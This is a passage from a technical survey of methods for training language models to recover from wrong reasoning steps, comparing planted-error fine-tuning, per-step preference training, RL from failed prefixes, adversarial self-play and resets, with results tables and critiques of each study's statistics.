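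The researchers then added the corrections only after pretraining on error-free solutions. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, with LoRA, which uses fewer resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The table shows average accuracy across all the test sets. All the retry data had a 20% mistake rate.

| Training | Without masking | With masking |
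|---|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining only | 91.8% | – |
| Pretraining on retry data | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Error-free pretraining, then the smallest LoRA | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| Error-free pretraining, then the largest LoRA | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Error-free pretraining, then fine-tuning of all weights | 96.9% | 96.9% |

LoRA fine-tuning barely helped and sometimes made the model worse. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining, so Ye and colleagues regard it as continued pretraining. They conclude that developers should include corrections in pretraining, because correcting errors is a very different skill from reasoning without errors.

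Masking seems worthwhile in fine-tuning, even if it is unnecessary in pretraining. With the smallest LoRA in the table, masking added more than 5 points. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports a gain of over 2 points from masking a coding agent's failed actions while keeping them in the context.

### Errors planted during fine-tuning

Wu, Kapur, Sahai and Russell (2025) tested this method on existing models in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They took the idea from self-driving cars. A driving program trained only on correct driving drifted until it straddled the lane boundary. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the program to steer back.

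Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. They trained one version of each model on correct solutions only and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors. Each error was followed by an admission of the mistake and then the correct step. They excluded the wrong steps from the loss.

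Their example multiplies 1234 by 5678. The solution first multiplies 1234 by each digit of 5678, which gives 9872, 8638, 7404 and 6170. It then adds the results, shifted to the right places:

9872 + 86380 = 96252
96252 + 740400 = 836652
836652 + 6170000 = 7006652.

In the version with a planted error, the first sum is 106252. The leftmost column should add up to 9, including the carry, but the planted error makes it 10 and carries a 1. The example then reads "Ah! I made a mistake", corrects the sum to 96252 and continues correctly. If the solution had continued from 106252, the final answer would have been 7016652, which is 10,000 too high.

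To test the models, the researchers cut a solution off right after its first error and let the model continue. They checked whether the next step flagged the mistake and whether the step after that was correct. Some errors came from the program that had inserted errors into the training data. The others were on-policy errors, which the version trained on correct solutions had made when it solved problems freely.

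| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | On-policy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |

The models clearly learned to respond to planted errors, but much of what they learned didn't transfer to real ones. Even the "on-policy" errors came from a sibling of the tested model, so the results for a model's own errors could be worse.

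Sometimes the model wrote that it had made a mistake and then repeated it. In the example above, it would write "Ah! I made a mistake" and then 106252 again. For Qwen on multiplication, such repetition accounted for 25% of the failures to correct an on-policy error. Wu and colleagues also write that a model that recognised an error without correcting it almost always repeated the original step. The first statement implies that Qwen repeated the step for 15% of the errors, a quarter of the 60% it failed to correct, but the second implies a figure close to 38%, the share it recognised without correcting. Repetition is evidently common, but its exact rate is unclear.

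Training on planted errors also improved overall accuracy only a little. The gain was under 5 points for every model in multiplication. In Sudoku, it was about 10 points for Qwen and Llama, and Gemma didn't improve.

These gains are a poor measure of how well correction worked. In multiplication, Qwen solved 92% of the problems after training on correct solutions. Even fairly successful correction would add little to this, since correcting 40% of the remaining errors would raise accuracy to only about 95% by the earlier formula, 1 − w(1 − R). Llama had the opposite problem, because it solved only 2% and probably made several errors in most solutions.

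Correction can't easily explain Qwen's gain in Sudoku. Even if every solution contained an error, recognising 8% of the errors would add at most 8 points. Training on planted errors may therefore also have taught Qwen to make fewer mistakes.

### Why high coverage was not enough

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the planted errors and the errors that the models make themselves, although they had taken care to avoid one. They studied the mistakes of models trained on correct solutions, sorted them into six types and adjusted the frequencies using a separate model.

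They then used multiplication to check whether the program's errors matched the models' own. For each model, they collected 100 solutions with an on-policy error and had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of the step where the error occurred. The model's exact error appeared among these versions 95.3% of the time for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama.

Appearing once in 10,000 tries is a weak requirement, because an error that the program produces only 3 times in 10,000 would meet it about 95% of the time. But the researchers also report that in 70% of Qwen's cases, the program produced the exact error with a probability above 15%. Most of Qwen's errors were therefore common among the planted ones, so rarity can't explain why it corrected only 40% of them.

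A more likely explanation is that the planted errors were rarely at the steps Qwen gets wrong, because the program placed them at random. Each solution has seven calculations, so if a failed solution typically contains one wrong step, Qwen gets only about 1% of steps wrong. About 99% of the planted errors would then be at steps it could compute correctly.

On those steps, a simple rule is enough to detect and fix an error. The model computes the result itself and, if it differs from the written one, writes its own. The rule fails when the model's own calculation is wrong in a way that matches the written number. If the model labels the step a mistake anyway, its new calculation is likely to give the same wrong number. This would account for both the missed errors and the repetition.

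The explanation is an inference from the published results, but it also fits the finding that choosing tokens more randomly didn't noticeably improve correction in multiplication. This finding suggests that the models still assigned the highest probability to the wrong result. The explanation is close to the researchers' view that a model's errors depend on the context. Planted errors that match the model's wrong numbers aren't enough if they rarely occur where the model would go wrong.

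This explanation fits Sudoku less well. Wu and colleagues chose it because checking a move is much easier than finding one, and they allowed only moves into cells with a single possible number. Qwen should have been able to check its own moves, yet it recognised only 8% of the wrong ones. A mismatch between the training errors and the model's own is more plausible here, because the researchers measured coverage only for multiplication. Models trained only on moves that broke the rules didn't learn to correct errors, so the final training data also included legal moves that were not yet forced.

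Researchers could separate the two explanations by planting a different wrong number at a step that the model gets wrong on its own. If the model recognised this error as often as other planted errors, the cause would be the kind of error. If it recognised this error less often, the cause would be the difficulty of the step.

### Why the two studies disagree

The difference in training stage can't fully explain the two studies' different results. Ye and colleagues had the most success when they included corrections from the start, but fine-tuning was enough to teach Wu's Qwen model to correct 99% of planted errors in multiplication. The model could not apply this behavior to on-policy errors.

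Training on corrections can also begin after a model has been pretrained. *RetrySQL* (Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues, 2025) continued training an existing 1.5-billion-parameter code model on 9,135 questions about databases. For each question, the model had to write reasoning steps and then a query in SQL, a database language. The planted errors were steps taken from elsewhere in the same solution. Training all the weights on this data raised accuracy by up to 4 points compared with training on error-free steps, but LoRA was again ineffective. The model's confidence was also lower in the steps it retracted than in their replacements, which suggests that its corrections reflected real uncertainty and not just imitation of the format.

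LoRA can still work when a model can already correct itself. Tsui used it to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that contained corrections. The blind spot for errors in the model's own reply shrank by 76%, and accuracy after an error in its own GSM8K solution rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned when to correct itself rather than how to do the calculations.

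The difference probably comes from the models' earlier training. Ye's models had trained only on perfect solutions generated by a program, whereas Llama had trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after an error reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3% across 14 models, without any training, so fine-tuning may only have had to trigger an existing ability. But Tsui tested the fine-tuned model on planted errors and another model's mistakes, so it could still fail on its own mistakes, as Wu's models did.

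The tasks also differ in how much a second attempt helps. In Ye's problems, the model can detect that a quantity isn't ready to compute by checking whether the solution has already given the numbers it depends on, and it can often compute one of several other quantities instead. In multiplication, checking a sum means doing it again, and only one result is right. A model that makes a mistake in the sum is likely to make the same mistake in the check.

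Finally, the studies measured different things. Ye and colleagues report accuracy and the number of retries, but not the share of real mistakes that their models corrected. Retry data labels certain steps as premature, so it could also teach a model to avoid such steps. Ye and colleagues suggest that the version of the data that is easier to produce encourages the model not to skip steps. The two studies may therefore disagree less than their titles and conclusions suggest, because training on planted errors could improve accuracy without making a model much better at correcting its own errors.

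A third experiment shows that a model can learn the form of a correction without getting better at correcting. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers changed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to push it off topic. They fine-tuned it on examples that strayed from the topic and then returned to it, masking the off-topic text. As the share of these examples rose from 10% to 90%, the model tried to correct itself more often, but its attempts were no more successful.

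### Correcting the model's own errors

If planted errors occur in the wrong places, the natural next step is to train on the model's own errors. Ross and colleagues' DAgger did this for other kinds of programs by having an expert supply the right action in situations the learner had reached. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) explains why this matters for long tasks. In the worst case, the error of a program trained only on situations the expert reached grows with the square of the number of steps, while with DAgger it grows in proportion to the number of steps. If a task becomes ten times as long, the error grows tenfold with DAgger and a hundredfold without it.

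*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) applies the idea to software agents. The student model starts a task, an expert model takes over partway through, and the student trains on the results that pass the software's tests. This gives the student examples that start from situations it reached itself, including those it reached by mistake.

A model can also generate its own corrections. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had R1 distills with 7 and 14 billion parameters attempt 3,000 difficult mathematics problems eight times each. They cut each failed attempt off halfway, sampled five continuations from that point and kept those that reached the right answer. During training, the failed beginning stayed in the context, but the loss covered only the continuation.

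They compared this with rejection fine-tuning on the same number of solutions.

| Model and test | Before training | RFT | Reflective Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 34.7% | 37.5% |
| 7B, Minerva | 37.6% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 43.3% | 45.3% |
| 14B, Minerva | 43.8% | 47.4% | 50.7% |

The method beat RFT on all seven benchmarks for both models, but mostly by small margins. The 2.8-point lead on AIME 2025 amounts to less than one of the 30 problems, although the scores are averages over 32 attempts at each problem. The gap was larger with more data. The 7-billion-parameter model's RFT score on AIME 2025 fell from 35.3% to 30.0% when the training set grew from 8,000 to 10,000 solutions, while Reflective Recovery generally kept improving.

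Chen and colleagues credit the gains to learning to recover from errors. That may be right, but the first half of a failed attempt doesn't always contain a mistake. Failed attempts also tend to come from harder problems than successful ones, so the two training sets probably differed in difficulty. Keeping the first three quarters of the attempts instead of the first half should have included more errors. This change raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 by 3.3 points but lowered its scores on five of the other six benchmarks and left the sixth unchanged.

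Other methods train on a model's failed attempts but remove the error first. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a reference solution and asked it to find the first mistake in its own failed attempt and write a replacement step. The model then trained on the correct steps before the mistake and the new step. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had another model repair a student model's failed reasoning about documents, then trained the student on the repaired version. Both methods improved accuracy, but removing the error means the model gets no practice at continuing after a wrong step.

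The *InT* experiments also suggest why deleting a wrong step isn't enough. *InT* took 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts and sampled 32 continuations from several points.

| Where the model continued from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| After its wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.073% | 31 |
| After a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 |
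| After a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Removing the mistake made almost no difference, because the model still lacked the knowledge to continue. These problems were exceptionally hard for it, so the result doesn't apply to slips like 14 × 6 = 82. But it shows that a model can fail after a wrong step without depending on that step. Correction training can help such a model only if it also provides the missing knowledge.

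Another approach trains models directly against building on errors. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses training examples that pair two continuations of the same wrong step, one that corrects it and one that builds on it. The loss makes the correction more likely relative to the other continuation. For example, after 14 × 6 = 82, training would raise the probability of "14 × 6 is 84, not 82" relative to "82 − 10 = 72".

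The most direct test so far of supervised correction on a model's own errors gave a disappointing result. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal took failed attempts by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and had GPT-5.6-Sol mark a mistake in each and write an instruction for repairing it. A copy of the same Qwen model, given the instruction and the worked solution, then wrote a correct continuation from the mistake. Training on these continuations replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the updates in another method, which trains the model to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself that is given the solution.

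The more corrections the models trained on, the better they predicted corrections for new questions. But when they had to continue from a mistake themselves, they succeeded less often than models trained without the corrections. Training on corrections alone also lowered average accuracy on five competition benchmarks, by 7.25 points for the smaller model and 2.42 for the larger one, compared with no training.

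The corrections may not have been good examples of noticing an error. In a separate test, Qwen models that could see the solution recovered from wrong prefixes 74.5% to 88.5% of the time, but when asked to judge such prefixes, they flagged only 13% to 25.5% as wrong. A model can use the solution to reach the right answer without identifying the error, and a student model trained on its continuations may not learn to identify errors.

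Qiu and Agarwal call the correction experiment a small pilot. It tested the models on 25 and 20 new questions, so each question was worth 4 or 5 percentage points. The models could already solve 86% to 92% of them, which left little room for improvement. The loss of accuracy on the larger benchmarks is harder to dismiss. In a control experiment with the smaller model, the researchers traced it to the correction continuations, not to the failed attempts that preceded them.

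## Step-level credit and reinforcement learning from wrong prefixes

SFT gives equal weight to every token it trains on, and ordinary RL rewards or penalises an attempt as a whole. If an attempt at the pen problem contains 14 × 6 = 82 and ends in 72 pens, RL makes the valid subtraction less likely along with the wrong multiplication. To make training more specific, some researchers estimate how much each step helps or harms, while others start the model's attempts from a wrong prefix, so that it earns a reward only if it recovers.

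### How much a single step is worth

Setlur and colleagues borrow two quantities from RL. The Q-value of a step is the chance that the solution ends in the correct answer if the model continues from that step:

Q(yᵢ) = P(correct final answer | x, y₁, …, yᵢ).

Researchers estimate it by letting the model complete the solution several times. For a wrong step, the Q-value is simply the recovery rate from the prefix that ends with that step. The advantage of a step is the change it makes:

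A(yᵢ) = Q(yᵢ) − Q(yᵢ₋₁).

The earlier problem about Betty's $100 wallet shows why this is useful. Betty has half of the money, her parents give her $15, her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents, and she needs to know how much more to save. The model's solution reaches the right answer, $5, despite including the useless step 100 × 2 = 200. The percentages below are invented, based on an assumed 85% chance that the model solves the problem from the question alone.

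| Step | Chance of success after it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The grandparents give 2 × 15 = 30 | 88% | +3 points |
| The gifts come to 30 + 15 = 45 | 90% | +2 points |
| Betty needs 100 × 2 = 200 | 60% | −30 points |
| Betty needs 100 / 2 = 50 | 95% | +35 points |
| She still needs 50 − 45 = 5 | 100% | +5 points |

An answer check accepts this solution, and SFT on it would reinforce all five steps. The advantage singles out the third step. Setlur and colleagues show each step's estimated advantage by shading instead of numbers, and the shading on the 200 indicates a low value.

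The advantage measures how much a step changes a particular model's chance of reaching the correct answer, not whether the step is wrong. If a stronger model never used the 200, the step's advantage would be about zero for that model. A correct step can also have a negative advantage if it starts a route that the model often fails to finish.

### Training against the first bad step

The version of the method that Setlur and colleagues used in most experiments works as follows.

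1. Train a model by SFT and collect eight of its failed solutions to each question.
2. Sample five completions after each step of a failed solution.
3. Find the first step from which all five completions fail, and cut the solution off right after it.
4. Pair the cut solution with a correct solution to the same question, and train the model to prefer the correct one.

For the last step they use direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training on pairs of better and worse responses. If y⁺ is the correct solution, y⁻ is the cut one and π₀ is the model before this training, the standard loss is

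−log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]).

The loss falls when the model π raises the probability of y⁺, or lowers that of y⁻, relative to π₀. The number β controls how far π can move from π₀. Because y⁻ ends at the bad step, the loss doesn't penalise valid arithmetic after that step.

Setlur and colleagues also prove a result about an idealised version. In that version, the two solutions in a pair are identical up to some point and differ only in the next step, and steps with a higher advantage are more likely to be the preferred ones. The best possible model then gives each step a probability proportional to

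π₀(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) × exp(A(yᵢ) / β).

With the invented numbers above and β = 0.3, the value they used for GSM8K, the formula multiplies the weight of the 200 step by about 0.37 and the weight of the next step by about 3.2. The practical version only approximates this, because its correct and failed solutions generally don't share a beginning.

This training raised accuracy by more than 6 points in the experiment with planted spurious steps. The gain fits the view that per-step training can undo what the model learned from those steps, although the training also supplied new examples of failure.

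On ordinary data, SFT would need about eight times as many synthetic problems to match the accuracy of per-step training, and twice as many to match rejection fine-tuning. Because accuracy improves slowly with extra data, even the eightfold gain in data efficiency means only a modest gain in accuracy. By the scaling rates given earlier, eight times the data cuts the error by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

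The gain evidently depends a lot on where the failed solution is cut, since failed solutions alone don't explain it. When the researchers paired whole correct solutions with whole failed ones, DPO did not improve on SFT, and they had to tune β to limit the damage.

The basic method looks for bad steps only in solutions with wrong answers, so it penalises a step like Betty's 200 only if similar steps appear in failed solutions. The full algorithm also searches correct solutions for steps with a low Q-value and trains against those. This lowered the error on MATH further for every amount of data tested.

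Per-step training directly makes bad steps less likely, so these results don't show that the model became better at handling a wrong prefix. Training may also change how often the model recovers from bad steps, but testing that would require giving the model the same wrong prefixes before and after training.

### When the model succeeds despite the bad step

Per-step training discourages a bad step only if the step causes failures. Suppose the model writes 100 × 2 = 200 in nearly every solution to Betty's problem but has learned to get the right answer anyway. Completions after that step will mostly succeed, so the step's estimated advantage will be high and training will reinforce it. The model then writes the step more often, and the next estimate may be even higher. Setlur and colleagues describe this as a downward spiral. The habit does no harm on the training problems but can lead to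 wrong answers on new ones.

Using five completions has a similar problem. A step is marked wrong only if all five fail, which happens with probability (1 − q)⁵ if the recovery rate after the step is q. This is 77% for a step with a recovery rate of 5%, 33% at 20% and only 3% at 50%, so a mistake that makes half of the completions fail will usually go undetected. Setlur and colleagues count any success among the five because it makes the estimates less noisy, but they acknowledge that a large number of completions can make a bad step look good.

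They used star graphs to demonstrate the dependence on the starting model. In these graphs, the model has to choose the right arm at the center and can then look up the rest of the path. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small 2019 model with 125 million parameters, on 30,000 graphs with two arms, then began per-step training from three checkpoints of the same SFT run.

| SFT iterations before per-step training | State of the SFT model | Effect of per-step training on new graphs |
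|---|---|---|
| 60 | Undertrained | Error falls sharply |
| 200 | Lowest validation loss | Error falls sharply |
| 580 | Overtrained | No improvement over SFT |

At iteration 60, the model still often chose the wrong arm on its training graphs, so the first node had a lower Q-value than the others and per-step training concentrated on it. By iteration 580, the model had memorised the first node for the training graphs. Nearly every completion succeeded, so the first node's Q-value no longer stood out and per-step training had nothing left to correct.

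This suggests estimating Q-values on problems the model has not trained on, where a memorised step would fail. It should also help to start from an SFT model that has not fully fitted its data. In their mathematics experiments, Setlur and colleagues trained the model that generated solutions for RFT for two passes through the SFT data, and the SFT models they evaluated for up to five.

The star-graph result is also about choosing the right arm, not about leaving the wrong one, which the answer format doesn't allow.

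### Rewarding recovery from planted errors

A more direct way to improve recovery is to put the wrong step in the prefix and use RL to reward continuations that reach the right answer. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* with Qwen3-4B and 500 competition problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote the flawed openings, each a single step with one mistake. In one test problem, the opening gives each interior angle of a regular n-sided polygon as 180n/(n − 2) degrees, the correct formula with its fraction upside down.

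One model trained on clean problems alone, and three trained on mixtures of clean problems and flawed openings. A correct final answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. Each test used 100 problems.

| Training | Clean problems | Problems with a flawed opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| RL on clean problems only | 41% | 19% |
| RL with calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| RL with reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
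| RL with both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

Amjith and colleagues conclude that training on flawed openings improves recovery without reducing ordinary accuracy, and that ordinary RL makes models slightly more susceptible to misleading openings. They also say that the overlapping error bars prevent strong conclusions about flawed openings, and this caution deserves more weight than their conclusions. With 100 problems, each figure in the last column has a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference between two models has a standard error of nearly 6.

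The 5-point lead of mixed training over clean-only RL is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. All the models faced the same problems, which could make the comparison more precise, but not enough to rule out chance. Even if the mixed model solved every problem the clean-only model solved plus five more, a split that lopsided would arise by chance one time in 16. The drop from 20% to 19% after clean-only RL is a single problem. The experiment can rule out only very large effects, such as clean-only RL cutting recovery by more than half.

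The training was also limited to 150 steps, with two attempts at each problem and at most 1,024 tokens per attempt. With two attempts, GRPO learns only when one succeeds and the other fails. At a success rate of 20%, that happens in 32% of pairs. A longer run with more attempts could well produce a larger effect.

### Starting from the model's own failures

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* uses errors that the model itself made. The original aim was to get more out of problems that have become too easy for RL. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the strength of GRPO's training signal is proportional to

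√(p(1 − p)),

which is greatest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p approaches 1. When a model solves a problem 127 times out of 128, a group of 16 attempts contains a failure only about 12% of the time. In all the other groups the attempts have the same reward, and the model learns nothing.

The researchers sampled 128 solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The model succeeded in 121 to 127 attempts on 2,147 of the problems. For each of these, they took one failed solution, cut it at every tenth of its length and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. They then kept the prefix whose continuations succeeded closest to half the time, and trained the model with RL to continue from it.

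RL from failed prefixes raised average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. RL on the same problems without the prefixes reached only 40.7%. RL on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty reached 44.0%, or 44.4% with a higher length limit, so adding the failed prefixes improved accuracy about as much as switching to new, harder problems.

The recovery test used the 131 questions described earlier, with prefixes covering 10% to 90% of a solution. Every model did worse as a wrong prefix got longer, but the two trained on failed prefixes declined more slowly throughout. The table shows the results for 30% prefixes.

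| Training | No prefix | Wrong prefix | Correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond distillation | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| RL on nearly always solved problems | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| RL on medium-difficulty problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| RL from failed prefixes, chosen for 50% success | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| RL from failed prefixes, cut halfway | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

A wrong prefix lowered the original model's score by 12.0 points, but lowered the scores of the two models trained on failed prefixes by 6.5 and 3.3 points. This is among the best evidence that training can reduce a model's dependence on its own wrong steps.

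However, these two models also gained less from correct prefixes. The researchers call this a mild trade-off, but it may be more serious, because a model that gave less weight to every prefix would also lose less from wrong prefixes and gain less from correct ones. In the model whose prefixes were chosen for 50% success, the loss from wrong prefixes shrank by 46% and the gain from correct ones by 40%. These figures are so close that the model may be no better than before at telling right steps from wrong ones. The model trained on solutions cut halfway looks better, since its loss shrank by 73% and its gain by 39%.

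The trade-off makes sense because every prefix in the training data came from a failed solution, so distrusting the prefix was usually a good policy. Including correct prefixes might teach the model to check the prefix first, but correct prefixes for easy problems bring back the weak training signal. When the researchers mixed in ordinary problems that the model did not yet reliably solve, the resulting model averaged only 42.3% on the benchmarks, and they did not test its recovery from wrong prefixes.

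The failed prefixes also go out of date as the model improves. After 600 training steps, accuracy stopped rising, so the researchers collected new failures from the improved model and trained for another 600 steps. This raised average accuracy by half a percentage point, to 45.0%.

### A model that writes its own traps

Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, have a model produce misleading steps for itself. They start with questions that the model answers correctly four times out of four, so that later failures are unlikely to reflect a lack of ability. The method, GASP, then repeats this procedure:

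1. The model writes a correct solution, and the program cuts it at the beginning or after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length.
2. With a special prompt, the same model rewrites roughly the next tenth of the solution so that it is misleading but still reads well.
3. The model continues from the rewritten passage under its normal prompt.
4. A correct final answer earns a reward for the continuation, and a wrong one earns a reward for the misleading passage.

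As the model gets better at recovering, it has to write more effective traps to earn the second reward, which keeps the training difficult. The model also learns to write convincing mistakes on request, as a side effect.

Li and colleagues found that rewards alone were inefficient because the model rarely recovered at first. If it recovers with probability p, a group of G attempts contains at least one success with probability

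1 − (1 − p)ᴳ.

For p = 2% and eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is only 15%. They therefore added a form of imitation. They show the model both the original passage and the misleading one and ask it to write a short repair. They then train the model to write this repair when it sees only the misleading passage. This resembles the supervised corrections in the previous section, but is combined with RL.

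The table shows recovery on GSM8K questions after misleading passages written by GPT-5, which was not used to write the training passages. The last column shows how often each model, before and after GASP, corrected its own wrong solutions when asked in a new request to revise them.

| Model | Before training | Rewards only | With GPT-5's repairs | With the model's own repairs | Own wrong solutions corrected |
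|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4% | 34.4% | 52.7% | 95.6% | 0.2% → 6.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3% | 36.7% | 56.0% | 98.6% | 0.2% → 8.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 40.5% | 61.4% | 98.2% | 2.3% → 9.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 66.9% | 98.7% | 4.2% → 10.7% |

Accuracy also rose on unaltered GSM8K questions, for instance from 58.7% to 70.3% for the smallest distill.

It may seem odd that a model's own repairs were so much better than GPT-5's. Li and colleagues explain this with an approximation, in which the benefit of training on a repair is proportional to

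P(repair | wrong prefix) × P(success | wrong prefix, repair) × ‖g‖²,

where g is the gradient of the repair's log-probability. A repair that the model would almost never write has a small first factor, even if it is perfectly correct. The derivation considers only one small update and assumes that training on a repair has little effect on other text, so it can't account for the size of the gap. But their measurements do show that the models found GPT-5's repairs less likely than their own. Training on GPT-5's repairs also did more damage to accuracy on TruthfulQA, an unrelated test of factual questions.

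A maze experiment illustrates the role of repairs. A program first learned a reliable route to the goal, and the researchers then moved its starting point into a misleading corridor. When trained with rewards alone, the program wandered for a long time and partly forgot the original route. When it was also trained to imitate its own successful returns to the route, it recovered quickly and retained the rest of the route.

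After GASP, the models recovered from nearly all of GPT-5's planted errors but corrected only 6% to 11% of their own wrong solutions (last column of the table). Models trained by SFT on planted errors showed a similar gap. But the two tests also used different questions, since the planted errors were in questions the model always solved and its own errors were in questions it had just failed. When revising its own errors, the model is also given a finished solution in a new request, so it isn't continuing from a prefix. A fairer test would use the model's rare failures on questions it usually solves, as failure-prefix conditioning does. Planting errors in the questions a model fails would not help, because it could not solve them anyway.

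The low starting rates are also surprising. Tsui found that Qwen3-14B recovered from 84.3% of planted errors in its reasoning mode, whereas Qwen3-8B recovered from only 14.7% here. GPT-5's passages may be unusually misleading, but the difference is so large that the test conditions probably matter too.

### Does ordinary RL help with wrong steps?

Clean-only RL made almost no difference to recovery in a small experiment by Amjith and colleagues, and two larger comparisons also suggest that it does little to improve recovery. Li and colleagues found that, before GASP, DeepScaleR-1.5B recovered hardly more often than the R1 distill it was trained from using RL. In *Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, a wrong prefix lowered performance by 12.0 points before RL on medium-difficulty problems from the DeepScaleR dataset and by 16.9 points afterward.

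Li and Goyal, by contrast, found that the same RL made this model much better at recovering from a fragment of reasoning about another question. These results are compatible if ordinary RL mainly teaches a model to return to the question when the text goes off topic. A wrong step about the right question is still on topic, so the model has to check its content to notice the error.

The increase from 12.0 to 16.9 points may not mean that ordinary RL makes dependence worse, because each model continued from its own failed solutions, and those left after RL may have contained harder mistakes. But the models trained on failed prefixes faced the same bias and still did better, so the bias can't explain their advantage.

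### Going back to before the mistake

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restarts a model just before a wrong step instead of making it continue from that step. The model writes its solution in clearly separated steps. When an attempt fails, the model reads it and identifies the first wrong step. The program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model writes four new continuations from what remains. RL then compares these four with one another and trains the model only on the new text. The rest of the batch is four ordinary attempts at the whole question.

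In the pen problem, the model would return to the question and still have to calculate 14 × 6. Since all four continuations start from the same point, differences in their rewards must come from what the model writes after it. This gives some of the benefit of an advantage estimate without sampling completions after every step.

Samanta and colleagues also analyse an idealised version that perfectly identifies the steps where the model could do clearly better. If such steps make up a share p of those the model reaches, random resets need on the order of 1/p² times as many samples as this version and guarantee only about p times as much improvement per update. With p = 10%, that is about a hundred times the samples for a tenth of the guaranteed improvement.

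The researchers checked how well a trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo model found its mistakes on programming problems, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the reference. Only about half of the model's resets went back far enough to remove the first error. In the rest, this method too was training the model to continue from a wrong prefix. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the reset removed the error, compared with 16.3% when the error was still in the prefix.

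The benchmark results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Using 400 olympiad problems for training, the method produced the best score on seven of ten benchmarks for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and on six of ten for the OLMo model. On new olympiad problems, however, the Qwen model scored 25.5%, compared with 26.0% before training and 25.0% after ordinary RL. Its largest gain was in physics, where its score rose from 26.6% to 45.5%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three runs. Better handling of mathematical steps should have helped most on problems like those in training, so some of the gain elsewhere may have another cause, such as a more suitable answer format.

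Random resets reached 39.8% on the same physics test, so for Qwen much of the gain didn't depend on finding the mistake. The choice of reset point seems to have mattered more for OLMo, which reached a given pass rate in programming two to three times faster with self-chosen resets than with random resets or ordinary RL. Training and evaluation used the same 383 problems with different test cases, so this result measures learning speed but not how well the skill transfers to new problems.

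A reset that works as intended removes the wrong step from the prefix. Like per-step preference training, resetting therefore mainly teaches the model to avoid the mistake and gives it little practice at recovering.

### What each method needs and what it costs

All five methods need questions with answers that a program can check. Beyond that, their requirements are quite different.

| Method | Other requirements | Main extra cost | Test on the model's own errors |
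|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step preferences (Setlur and colleagues) | An SFT model that still fails after its bad steps | Five completions after each step of eight failed solutions per question | Trains on them, but measures overall accuracy |
| RL from planted errors (Amjith and colleagues) | Another model to write the errors | One short opening per problem | No |
| RL from failed prefixes (*Failure-Prefix Conditioning*) | Rare failures on problems the model usually solves | 5.3 billion tokens to find failures and choose prefixes | Yes, as prefixes |
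| Self-play (Li and colleagues) | A model that can write plausible mistakes and repairs | Generating the traps and repairs during training | Yes, but only as finished solutions to revise |
| Resets (Samanta and colleagues) | Separate steps, and a model that can find its mistakes | Sampling until an attempt fails, then locating the error | Yes, but half of the prefixes no longer contain the error |

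Per-step preference training takes a lot of compute because it samples many completions. For solutions with six steps, it can need 240 completions per question before training begins. Setlur and colleagues estimate that all their experiments took about 1,000 hours on machines with eight H100 processors.

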